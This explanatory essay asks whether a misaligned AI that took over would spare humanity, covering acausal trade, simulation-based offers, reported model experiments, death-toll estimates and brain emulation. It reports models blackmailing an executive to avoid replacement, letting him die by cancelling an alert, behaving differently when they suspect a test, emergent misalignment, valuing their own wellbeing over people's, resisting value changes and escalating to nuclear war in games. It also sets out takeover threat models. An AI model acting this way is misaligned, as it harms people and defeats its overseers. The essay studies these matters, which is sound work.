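In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares said that some alien buyers would give people the future they would have chosen, and others would buy them for reasons that made sense only to aliens. He doesn't find this prospect especially comforting, and he still thinks it fair to say that an AI that kills everyone and stores their scans for sale has killed us all.

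A buyer could in principle insist on living people. The AI would then have to decide, while still building its first factories, to accept a delay for a buyer it might never meet. Scans are a much safer investment, so this kind of trade gives an AI a better reason to record people than to leave them in their bodies.

### Trading with worlds that did better

An AI might also spare humans in exchange for something from a party it would never meet. This would be acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

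An AI that takes over might spare humans as part of a trade with humans in another world. Suppose that humans in one world solve alignment and end up with a large part of the universe, while in another world they fail and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over. The successful humans decide to fill ten planets with paperclips if they predict that this AI would spare the humans in its own world. The AI can't see those planets, but it can infer that people like the ones it defeated would probably make such an offer somewhere. If its goal includes paperclips in all worlds, it gets more of them by leaving one planet to its humans in exchange for ten planets of paperclips elsewhere.

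The two worlds might be very distant parts of the same universe, or branches of the same history. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, random events at the scale of atoms continually split history into branches, all of them real. Some branches with people much like us would then succeed where others failed.

For the trade to work, there must be enough successful worlds to cover the bill. Let *s* be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, and *c* the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people. For every success there are (1 − *s*) ÷ *s* failures, so if all the worlds are the same size, a successful civilisation has to pay at least

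*c* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

of everything it owns to rescue people in all the failed ones.

| Share of worlds where humans succeed | Price if sparing people costs a billionth | Price if keeping uploads costs a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 billionth | 1 trillionth |
| 1 in 10 | 9 billionths | 9 trillionths |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 percent | 1 millionth |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 times everything they own | 1 percent |

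If success is reasonably common, a rescue would take very few of the survivors' resources. If it is extremely rare, they might have enough to save humans as uploads but not in biological bodies, or might not have enough for either.

Some people think an AI might cooperate without working out anyone's offer in detail. It could treat its own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere choose. Being kind to weaker beings would then suggest that others are kind to the things it values, which gives it a reason to be kind. This is usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Christiano thinks this reasoning would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about whatever matters greatly to evolved civilisations. Soares says the idea has looked confused to him whenever he has examined it closely.

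### Matolcsi's simulation offer

David Matolcsi's proposal is meant to work even on an AI that has no interest in worlds it can't affect directly, by making it wonder whether its own world is real. He traces the idea to a 2007 mailing list message by Rolf Nelson, and it also appears briefly in the book *Superintelligence*.

In Matolcsi's version, a future humanity that has solved alignment runs many simulated civilisations, each about to build its first powerful AI. A young AI can't tell these simulations from reality. When a misaligned AI takes over one of them, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people alone, and change its own goals so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

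An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on. An AI in the real world can't rule out that it is one of the simulated ones, so it has to weigh the two possibilities. If *p* is the probability that it is in a simulation, it can expect to gain 10*p* planets by sparing people and to lose 1 − *p*. Sparing them is worthwhile when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

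which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If delay made the real cost higher than one planet, the simulators could raise the reward. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute that they could offer about one part in 10 million of humanity's resources, ten times his highest estimate for a year's delay.

Matolcsi also published a list of what he would give an AI for different outcomes. He would give the full ten planets for leaving everyone alone, with the amount reduced for each person the AI had killed while taking over. He would give two planets if the AI permanently left some humans alive and free. He would also give two if it killed everyone's body but ran their uploads in a virtual world, as long as his advisers were satisfied that the uploads had experiences like those of the originals. He would add up to ten more for improvements to the Earth. He hopes that future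 AIs will read the post and take it as evidence that people like him would really make the offer.

He lists several ways the argument could fail. There might be so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that the AI would give up trying to please any of them. Its goals might be so repugnant that no decent civilisation would give it planets. Or it might dismiss the argument as a proposal to give up a real planet for imaginary ones.

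### What Soares disputed, and what he conceded

Soares had argued against relying on ideas like these in an earlier post, and he and Matolcsi debated the proposal in the comments. Soares objected that the simulations added nothing, because an AI that cares about the real universe would care only how much the successful humans would give it, not how many simulated copies of it exist. He added that an AI that cares only about its own experiences might regard the scheme as a threat and ignore it on principle. Matolcsi answered that his offer wasn't a threat, since it would leave most AIs better off than if he had never made it. He agreed that an ideally rational AI wouldn't need the simulations, but thought the first AI to take over might be less rational and might respond to the suspicion that somebody was testing it.

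They also disagreed about whether the successful worlds would have enough resources to offer in trade. Soares pointed out that someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance doesn't necessarily think 20 percent of branches succeed. The outcome may already be nearly settled, without the person knowing which way. If success depended on 75 coin flips all landing the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and its survivors couldn't obtain a single star for the rest even by trading everything they had.

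Greenblatt used Soares's own career as a counterexample. Which child a couple conceives can depend on a random event, so a single quantum coin flip a few decades ago could have decided whether Soares existed. If his work reduces the risk of takeover by even one part in 10 billion, one coin flip can change humanity's chances by that much, and the share of successful branches can't be anywhere near as low as one in 10²². Matolcsi added that if Soares's work makes less difference than that, he should probably be buying malaria nets instead. Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago. He had meant the figure mainly for people already facing an AI takeover, and he was less sure about flips that began today.

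The reply moves the trade out of the 10²² case, but not very far down the table. Greenblatt admitted that bargaining would be hard if only one branch in 10 billion survived. Branches that split off longer ago may do better, but their inhabitants would have a huge number of doomed worlds to choose from and less reason to feel responsible for ours.

Greenblatt thought civilisations could solve this by agreeing, in effect, to insure each other before any of them knew who would succeed. Soares replied that nobody wants to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. The comparison is apt because it depends on whether a civilisation that has succeeded would honour a bargain it would have liked when it was still in danger. People who buy insurance before they know whether they will need it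 usually sign a contract, but these civilisations would have no contract.

Soares also doubted that the survivors would want to spend their resources this way. He guessed that one large flourishing universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. If so, any planet they gave to a paperclip maker would be a bad trade. An AI in another doomed world might also outbid the survivors by offering the paperclip maker two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples, leaving nothing for humans.

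Matolcsi found the objection about better uses baffling, because many people would gladly give up a few distant planets to stop an AI from killing their families. They could give these from their own share without asking anyone who disagreed. Matolcsi thought that if Soares expected humanity to refuse to give up so little to be rescued, he should say so when he warned people that AI would kill their children.

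Commenters made a better version of the objection, which is that Matolcsi is afraid now, but in a million years he will be safe and free to use the planets for something else. One compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth on toys. That seems right for some adults, and the scheme needs only some people to keep their promises. But the commenter pointed out that we stop caring much about extra money because we run out of good things to buy. People who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives might never run out, in which case giving up a hundred-millionth of their resources would be a real sacrifice.

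Another commenter noted that a victorious AI could also run simulations, in which a young AI is rewarded for ignoring humans, and that these would cancel the evidence from Matolcsi's simulations. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to offer more real planets than humanity does, as well as run simulations using few resources, and that some humans would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth.

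Matolcsi offered Soares a $100 bet on which of them a panel of judges would favour, and Soares changed his mind while they were still settling the terms. He had claimed that simulators would struggle to imitate AIs that really exist, because so many imaginary ones look just as plausible. A real AI could then be fairly sure that it was real. Matolcsi persuaded him that if the simulations were convincing enough, the AI would be no better than the simulators at telling real AIs from imaginary ones. The simulators could even skip the computing and quietly watch real planets until somebody there built a misaligned AI.

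Soares still thinks this is a complicated way of selling people to aliens, since the watchers could introduce themselves and buy the makers for one star instead of hiding and then paying the AI two stars for giving its makers one. He now accepts that a meaningful share of the buyers might be keeping a bargain rather than just following a whim, but he still expects such a takeover to mean death for most people and a strange future for anyone a buyer revives.

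Matolcsi believes his argument makes it hard to justify more than an 80 percent chance that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. He doesn't think the prospect of a reward for restraint would prevent a massacre. He writes that an AI expecting such a reward would probably not drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would drop them on the United States if that helped it take over the world.

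## What experiments on current models and expert estimates show

Christiano and Soares disagree about which kinds of mind would care about people. No superintelligence exists to settle the matter, but several teams have put today's commercial language models in invented situations where human lives conflict with some other goal.

### The trapped executive

In 2025 Anthropic had models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. A model could learn from the emails that the firm planned to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him. Anthropic called this kind of behaviour "agentic misalignment".

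The researchers then raised the stakes. Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, describes a version in which the model monitors the firm's emergency alerts and can cancel any that seem unimportant. Kyle, the executive, is stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and an automatic call for help has to pass through the model. Lawfare reports that, on average, the models canceled the call and let Kyle die.

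*I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself called this situation "highly improbable". The story gives the model a motive, a helpless victim and a single switch, a combination that rarely occurs in real offices. Some models may also have suspected a test. In one version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it decided it was a test. The model may behave worse when it thinks the consequences are real, or it may have taken the story more seriously in some runs, which affected both its verdict and its behaviour.

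According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and agentic misalignment was one of several problems the company found. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models that failed in other ways, by sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers. *I must delete the evidence* reports agents that covered up fraud and violent crime.

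Kyle's case is most relevant to deaths during a takeover, because he was an obstacle to the model's goal. It suggests that training had not given these models a firm rule against letting someone die. It is much less relevant to how an AI would act after a takeover, because nobody could then replace it.

### Narrow training that spreads

Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of writing computer code with security holes and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, so the code alone didn't cause it. The cause was apparently that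 the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question horribly and the next one normally. When they changed the schedule on which a model learned the narrow task, they found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a question before this training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterward. This suggests that the training draws on something the model already contains, perhaps learned from the many villains in the text it was first trained on.

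These models are the closest thing in a laboratory to an AI that actively wants to harm people. John-Clark Levin, who writes about AI risk, thinks they are a warning about the whole debate. He notes that when today's AIs defy humans, they usually seem to have slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. An AI like that wouldn't work out whether sparing humanity uses a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, and it might kill everyone even if this was risky and wasteful.

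Levin is right that the arguments about tiny costs assume a fairly rational AI. But a takeover would probably take months of patient, consistent work, and a model that talks like a villain in one answer out of five doesn't seem well suited to that. An AI could also stay rational until it had taken over, then become unstable because its circumstances no longer resembled anything in its training. No experiment has tested for this.

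### How models weigh lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models value by making them choose between possible states of the world. They wrote 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", showed a model two at a time, and asked it to answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to answer "A" regardless of the options, and then looked for a set of scores that would explain all the choices.

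Among the 23 models tested, such scores explained the larger models' choices well. A model with inconsistent preferences might prefer a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three options formed a loop like this.

The team then varied the quantities. For *N* units of something, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted the curve

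*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *U* is the score and *a* and *b* are numbers that differ from one thing to another. By finding the quantities of two things that get equal scores, they could work out an exchange rate. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

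Other results were more reassuring. More capable models tended to be more averse to gaining power by force, though there were a few exceptions. But larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed later, which could make a misaligned AI harder to correct.

A model gives up nothing by picking a letter, so it is hard to know how much these choices mean. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models' answers to opinion surveys changed with the wording and became closer to random when the order of the options varied. Mazeika's team found that large models chose consistently, which is some evidence that their choices are not pure noise. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent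 of the time.

The shape of the curve may matter more for human survival than the exchange rates do. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds the same amount to the score, so losing a billionth of one's galaxies lowers the score by the same small amount whether one owns a thousand or a trillion. An AI with such a curve would judge a loss as a share of what it had. It could therefore spare humanity even if this meant giving up billions of stars, while an AI that valued every star equally might not.

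Commenters on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research debated whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would spare them. One thought it would only if the AI gained less and less from each extra galaxy. Another called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of treating huge numbers as much the same. Greenblatt replied that he wasn't relying on diminishing returns, and that an AI might be willing to accept small losses to leave existing beings alone. He thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

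GPT-4o seems to value each additional life or gain in wellbeing less than the last, at least in a multiple-choice test. It could have learned this pattern from human writing, and nobody knows whether a much more capable AI would keep it.

Mazeika's team also tested patience by offering models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The team takes this to mean that such models give considerable weight to the distant future. But if an AI discounted delays to its own expansion in the same way, it could value the far future and still strongly prefer not to wait the first month. Greenblatt thinks sparing people would take about that long.

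### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models on decisions that could kill millions. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

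In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one went at least as far as threatening a strategic attack, which could destroy the enemy's cities. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

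All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Only Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 was also much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game against another model, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. A safety test without a deadline would have greatly understated how aggressive the model could be.

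The game's design encouraged some of this aggression. Payne gave one of the two leaders a reputation for being unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model that played that leader recklessly may have been following the role as written. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne describes the set-up as deliberately artificial, with invented countries and rules for winning, and notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

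Jensen and colleagues asked the question differently and got much less aggressive answers. They wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, between 8 and 22 percent of the time.

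GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap can't be entirely due to different models. Jensen's team asked for one piece of advice from a fixed list, whereas Payne's players spent many turns under attack from a rival. When Jensen's team added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and strikes rose by only about 4 percentage points. Fighting an opponent over many turns seems to change a model's behaviour far more than being told that the country is in danger.

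The models often gave different answers when asked the same crisis question again. A model's five answers all agreed only 43 percent of the time, and 24 percent of the time it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### From a chatbot to an AI in power

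Soares doesn't think kind behaviour in current models is much evidence that they care about people. He argues that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring about anyone, as an actor can play a nurse. If he is right, hostile behaviour is weak evidence of hostility too. A model that launches missiles in a war game might be predicting what a reckless leader would do, and the one that left Kyle to die might have been continuing the scenario as if it were a thriller.

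For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter, because an agent that controlled a real alarm would do harm by cancelling it whether or not it was playing a role. These tests are therefore fairly good evidence about the next few years, when companies will give similar models more access to important systems. They show that a model can behave well in one set-up and terribly in another that looks only slightly different.

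Experiments on current models are much weaker evidence about an AI that has taken over than about the models tested. Such an AI would probably be trained differently and be far more capable, and it would no longer have any reason to please its developers. A model that meant people harm but was too weak to succeed might give the same answers as a kind one. Most arguments about survival depend on whether an AI would give up a billionth of everything it could ever own to keep humans alive. None of these experiments tests that, since a model that owns nothing gives up nothing by saying yes.

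### Greenblatt's sum

Estimates of the death toll are mostly judgement because there is so little direct evidence. Greenblatt set out his estimate step by step, so readers can see where others disagree. In his notes, he assumes that a takeover has already happened.

He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive fails because of impatience, a race between AIs or neglect. That gives

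0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure to 15 percent, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

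An AI that actively wants to kill or alter people adds another 4 percent chance of extinction. The takeover itself has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone in the cases that expansion would have spared. Altogether, the chance of extinction is about

0.15 + 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23,

which Greenblatt rounds to 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, mostly because of the takeover. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

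0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to die and the other half to live.

One of the two especially controversial inputs is the 85 percent chance of a motive. A commenter puts the chance that an AI would spare people out of kindness at no more than about 25 percent, personally thinks it is much lower, and doubts that trade would help much. If the chance of any motive were only 15 percent, motives would save people from expansion in about 13 percent of cases instead of 72. The chance that expansion kills everyone would then rise from 15 percent to about 47, if everything else in Greenblatt's reasoning kept the same proportions.

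The other estimate is a 5 percent chance that the takeover itself kills everyone. Greenblatt compares takeovers to coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless because violence provokes resistance. He notes that in *AI 2027* the killing comes so late that it barely affects the AI's chance of winning, and that killing people earlier would have been a gamble. One commenter answers that coup leaders spare people because they want somebody to rule, which an AI would not need. If the AI were only slightly smarter than humanity, it would also have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so it might release a plague as soon as it had enough robots. Someone who found this convincing might put the chance at 40 percent.

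| Inputs | Expansion kills everyone | Active motives | Takeover kills everyone, if expansion or motives don't | Total chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | 15% | 4% | 5% | 23% | 50% |
| A 15% chance of a motive to spare people | 47% | 4% | 5% | 53% | 70% |
| A bloodier takeover | 15% | 4% | 40% | 51% | 68% |

The last column uses a death rate of 35 percent for cases where humanity survives. That rate is too low for the second and third rows, because whatever made extinction more likely would also kill more people in those cases.

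In a later comment, Greenblatt was more pessimistic, putting the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at maybe 35 percent and the chance of something close to extinction at maybe 25 percent. Using 25 percent instead of 15 in the first column gives totals of about 33 percent for extinction and 56 percent for expected deaths. He said that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction, and his discussion with one commenter was partly about whether uploading people without their consent counts as killing them.

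In the same comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at about 35 percent. He put the chance that trade would give them a reason to do so at about 75 percent, provided they care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one holding would be about 84 percent, close to the 85 percent in the original sum. But Greenblatt agrees that they are linked. If humans did not care about rescuing people in other worlds, he would also expect less kindness from AIs and from possible buyers. The combined chance should therefore be lower than 84 percent, even before allowing for AIs that ignore such trades.

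He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and doesn't think the answer should change what most people do. A takeover that killed a quarter of humanity would still be a catastrophe, and the survivors would have lost control of their future.

### Levin's two peaks

Levin argued in a 2026 reply that AI will probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everybody.

He thinks it unlikely that people would die passively while factories overheated the planet. Once they realised that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight as hard as they could. Most of them would live if they won, but if they lost, the AI would have learned that humans were dangerous and would kill the rest. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to take over gently but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident, and the survivors would have to be too weak to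 bother it.

Levin adds that societies tend to hold together under pressure and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they run out of beds and drugs. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. He also compares a takeover to an airline accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill only some of the passengers. A superintelligence would probably be either too constrained to do great harm or powerful enough to kill humanity many times over.

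The argument about fighting back is good for a takeover that humans notice while they still have armies. It is weaker for a takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, where people are content and the AI already controls the weapons by the time anyone sees a reason to resist. An AI that secure could also stop killing once it had won, because an unarmed third of humanity might be no more dangerous to it than an unarmed hundredth. Passengers also all sit in the same aircraft, whereas RAND doubts extinction partly because people are so widely scattered.

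Levin puts a 29 percent chance on extinction or something close to it, such as an AI keeping a few people in a kind of zoo. He gives 8 percent to outcomes in which a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of humanity, and 63 percent to those in which it kills less than 1 percent. These are overall chances, so the 63 percent includes futures where no takeover happens. If a takeover does happen, his expected death toll is around 89 percent of humanity, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

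His figures give that result if a takeover happens in the 29 and the 8 percent and nowhere else. If the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths are

(29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89.

This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which would fall within the 63 percent. If 10 of those 63 points were such takeovers, the result would fall to about 70 percent, and if 30 were, it would fall to about 49 percent, almost the same as Greenblatt's. A distribution with two peaks is therefore consistent with either answer. Levin and Greenblatt differ mainly over how often an AI would take control and leave nearly everyone alive.

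### Given a takeover, or overall

Christiano's best-known figure is also conditional. He thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but the chance is "more like a 50% than a 99%". Billions of deaths could mean a quarter of humanity or all of it, so this probability is a different quantity from Greenblatt's expected deaths, even though both are about half.

In 2023 Christiano also gave an overall chance of 22 percent for an AI takeover and 20 percent for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeovers accounted for 11 of those 20 points, and other causes around the same time accounted for the rest. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future in those ten years. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 percent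 one day and 66 percent another.

If AI could kill everyone only by taking over, the chance of extinction would be the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover kills everyone. In September 2026, Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade. If a takeover had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, a takeover in that decade would have to be more than 40 percent likely to match Hubinger's estimate. If that chance were 80 percent, a takeover would only have to be more than 12.5 percent likely. Two people could therefore agree with Hubinger about extinction but disagree greatly about how likely a takeover is.

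Buterin said on a podcast that he puts the chance of doom from AI at about 12 percent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. A listener commented that their own figures were 60 percent and 10 percent. The two give almost the same chance of extinction by 2050, but the listener considers doom five times as likely and expects that in most cases it would leave people alive until at least 2050.

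Surveys often ask about extinction and disempowerment together. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Half of those who answered gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question specified human inability to control the AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent, even though an outcome from one cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Different people answered the two versions, and the wording probably made loss of control easier to imagine. The survey shows that serious concern is common among AI researchers, but it doesn't show how many of them expect people to die.

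In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term predictions, debated for months and estimated the risks of extinction and catastrophe separately. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2 percent and 12 percent. Both groups thought extinction was around four to six times less likely than such a catastrophe, but the specialists' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

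The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, and both groups expected slower progress than there has been. The median superforecaster thought AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in July 2025. Part of the superforecasters' low figure may come from this error about timing, because anyone who expects powerful AI to arrive late will see fewer years before 2100 in which it could kill people. The error doesn't show that they were wrong about whether a powerful AI would do so.

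## How close brain emulation is

Whether there would be any uploads to survive also depends on timing. An upload can live through a plague only if it is already running when the plague starts. Otherwise, someone has to create it afterwards from a stored scan or a preserved brain, and if every biological human is dead, the AI would probably have to do it.

### From a brain to a running model

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal workings. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary left out. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

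Making an emulation starts with a dead brain, because nobody can see individual connections throughout a living one. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals so that it keeps its shape. They can cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Or they can soak it in a gel that swells it to around 20 times its size, so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses, the connections between neurons. This second method, expansion microscopy, can also show which proteins are present.

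Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. In the largest human sample so far, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million working years. AI is rapidly reducing this work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tools make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds.

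The next step is to infer how each cell and connection behaves, and this is now the main bottleneck. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how strongly it affects the next. Researchers want to measure this in living animals, but they have never recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Even in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, the best recordings cover about half. Recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible, so researchers hope to learn the rules governing how neurons and connections behave in small animals and apply them to a human wiring diagram.

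The brain's rules for learning may be the hardest part of an emulation to work out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that most brain models keep their connections fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. The memo compares an upload with slightly wrong learning rules to a person on long-term medication, who is recognisably the same but has a somewhat different personality.

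Running the model is less of an obstacle. Researchers at Fudan University in China have already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain, though, and the researchers had to guess the brain's wiring from MRI scans. The memo's author estimates that a more realistic emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run at human speed. With 20,000 chips, an upload would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, and all the AI chips the author expects to exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads.

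### What researchers have mapped

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All of it |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps the 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls this the largest brain map to date. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. With the same labour per neuron, mapping a human brain would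 take about 23 million years of work.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, almost as many as a fly's whole brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The human sample is even less finished. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but people had corrected only 104 of those in the original release.

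Mapping a whole mouse brain now looks much more achievable than it did recently. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that it would cost more than $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels for individual neurons, and AI tracing could reduce this to about $100 million and five years. But the map would provide only the wiring, which can fall far short of an emulation. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly 40 years and still can't emulate the worm faithfully.

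### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The company's chief executive, Andregg, claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy".

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly these neurons steer the virtual body, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The model largely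 leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the brain model switches on walking and grooming but the body produces the movements, so even a random signal might look like fly behaviour. Kenneth Hayworth, a brain preservation researcher who advised Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

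University of Washington researchers made a similar point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network between the two until the fly walked. A walking fly is therefore poor evidence that the brain model driving it is correct. The paper's reviewers accepted the warning but wanted to see whether a random network would do equally well. One suggested that the worm's circuits might supply a useful rhythm for walking, so the result might not be entirely meaningless.

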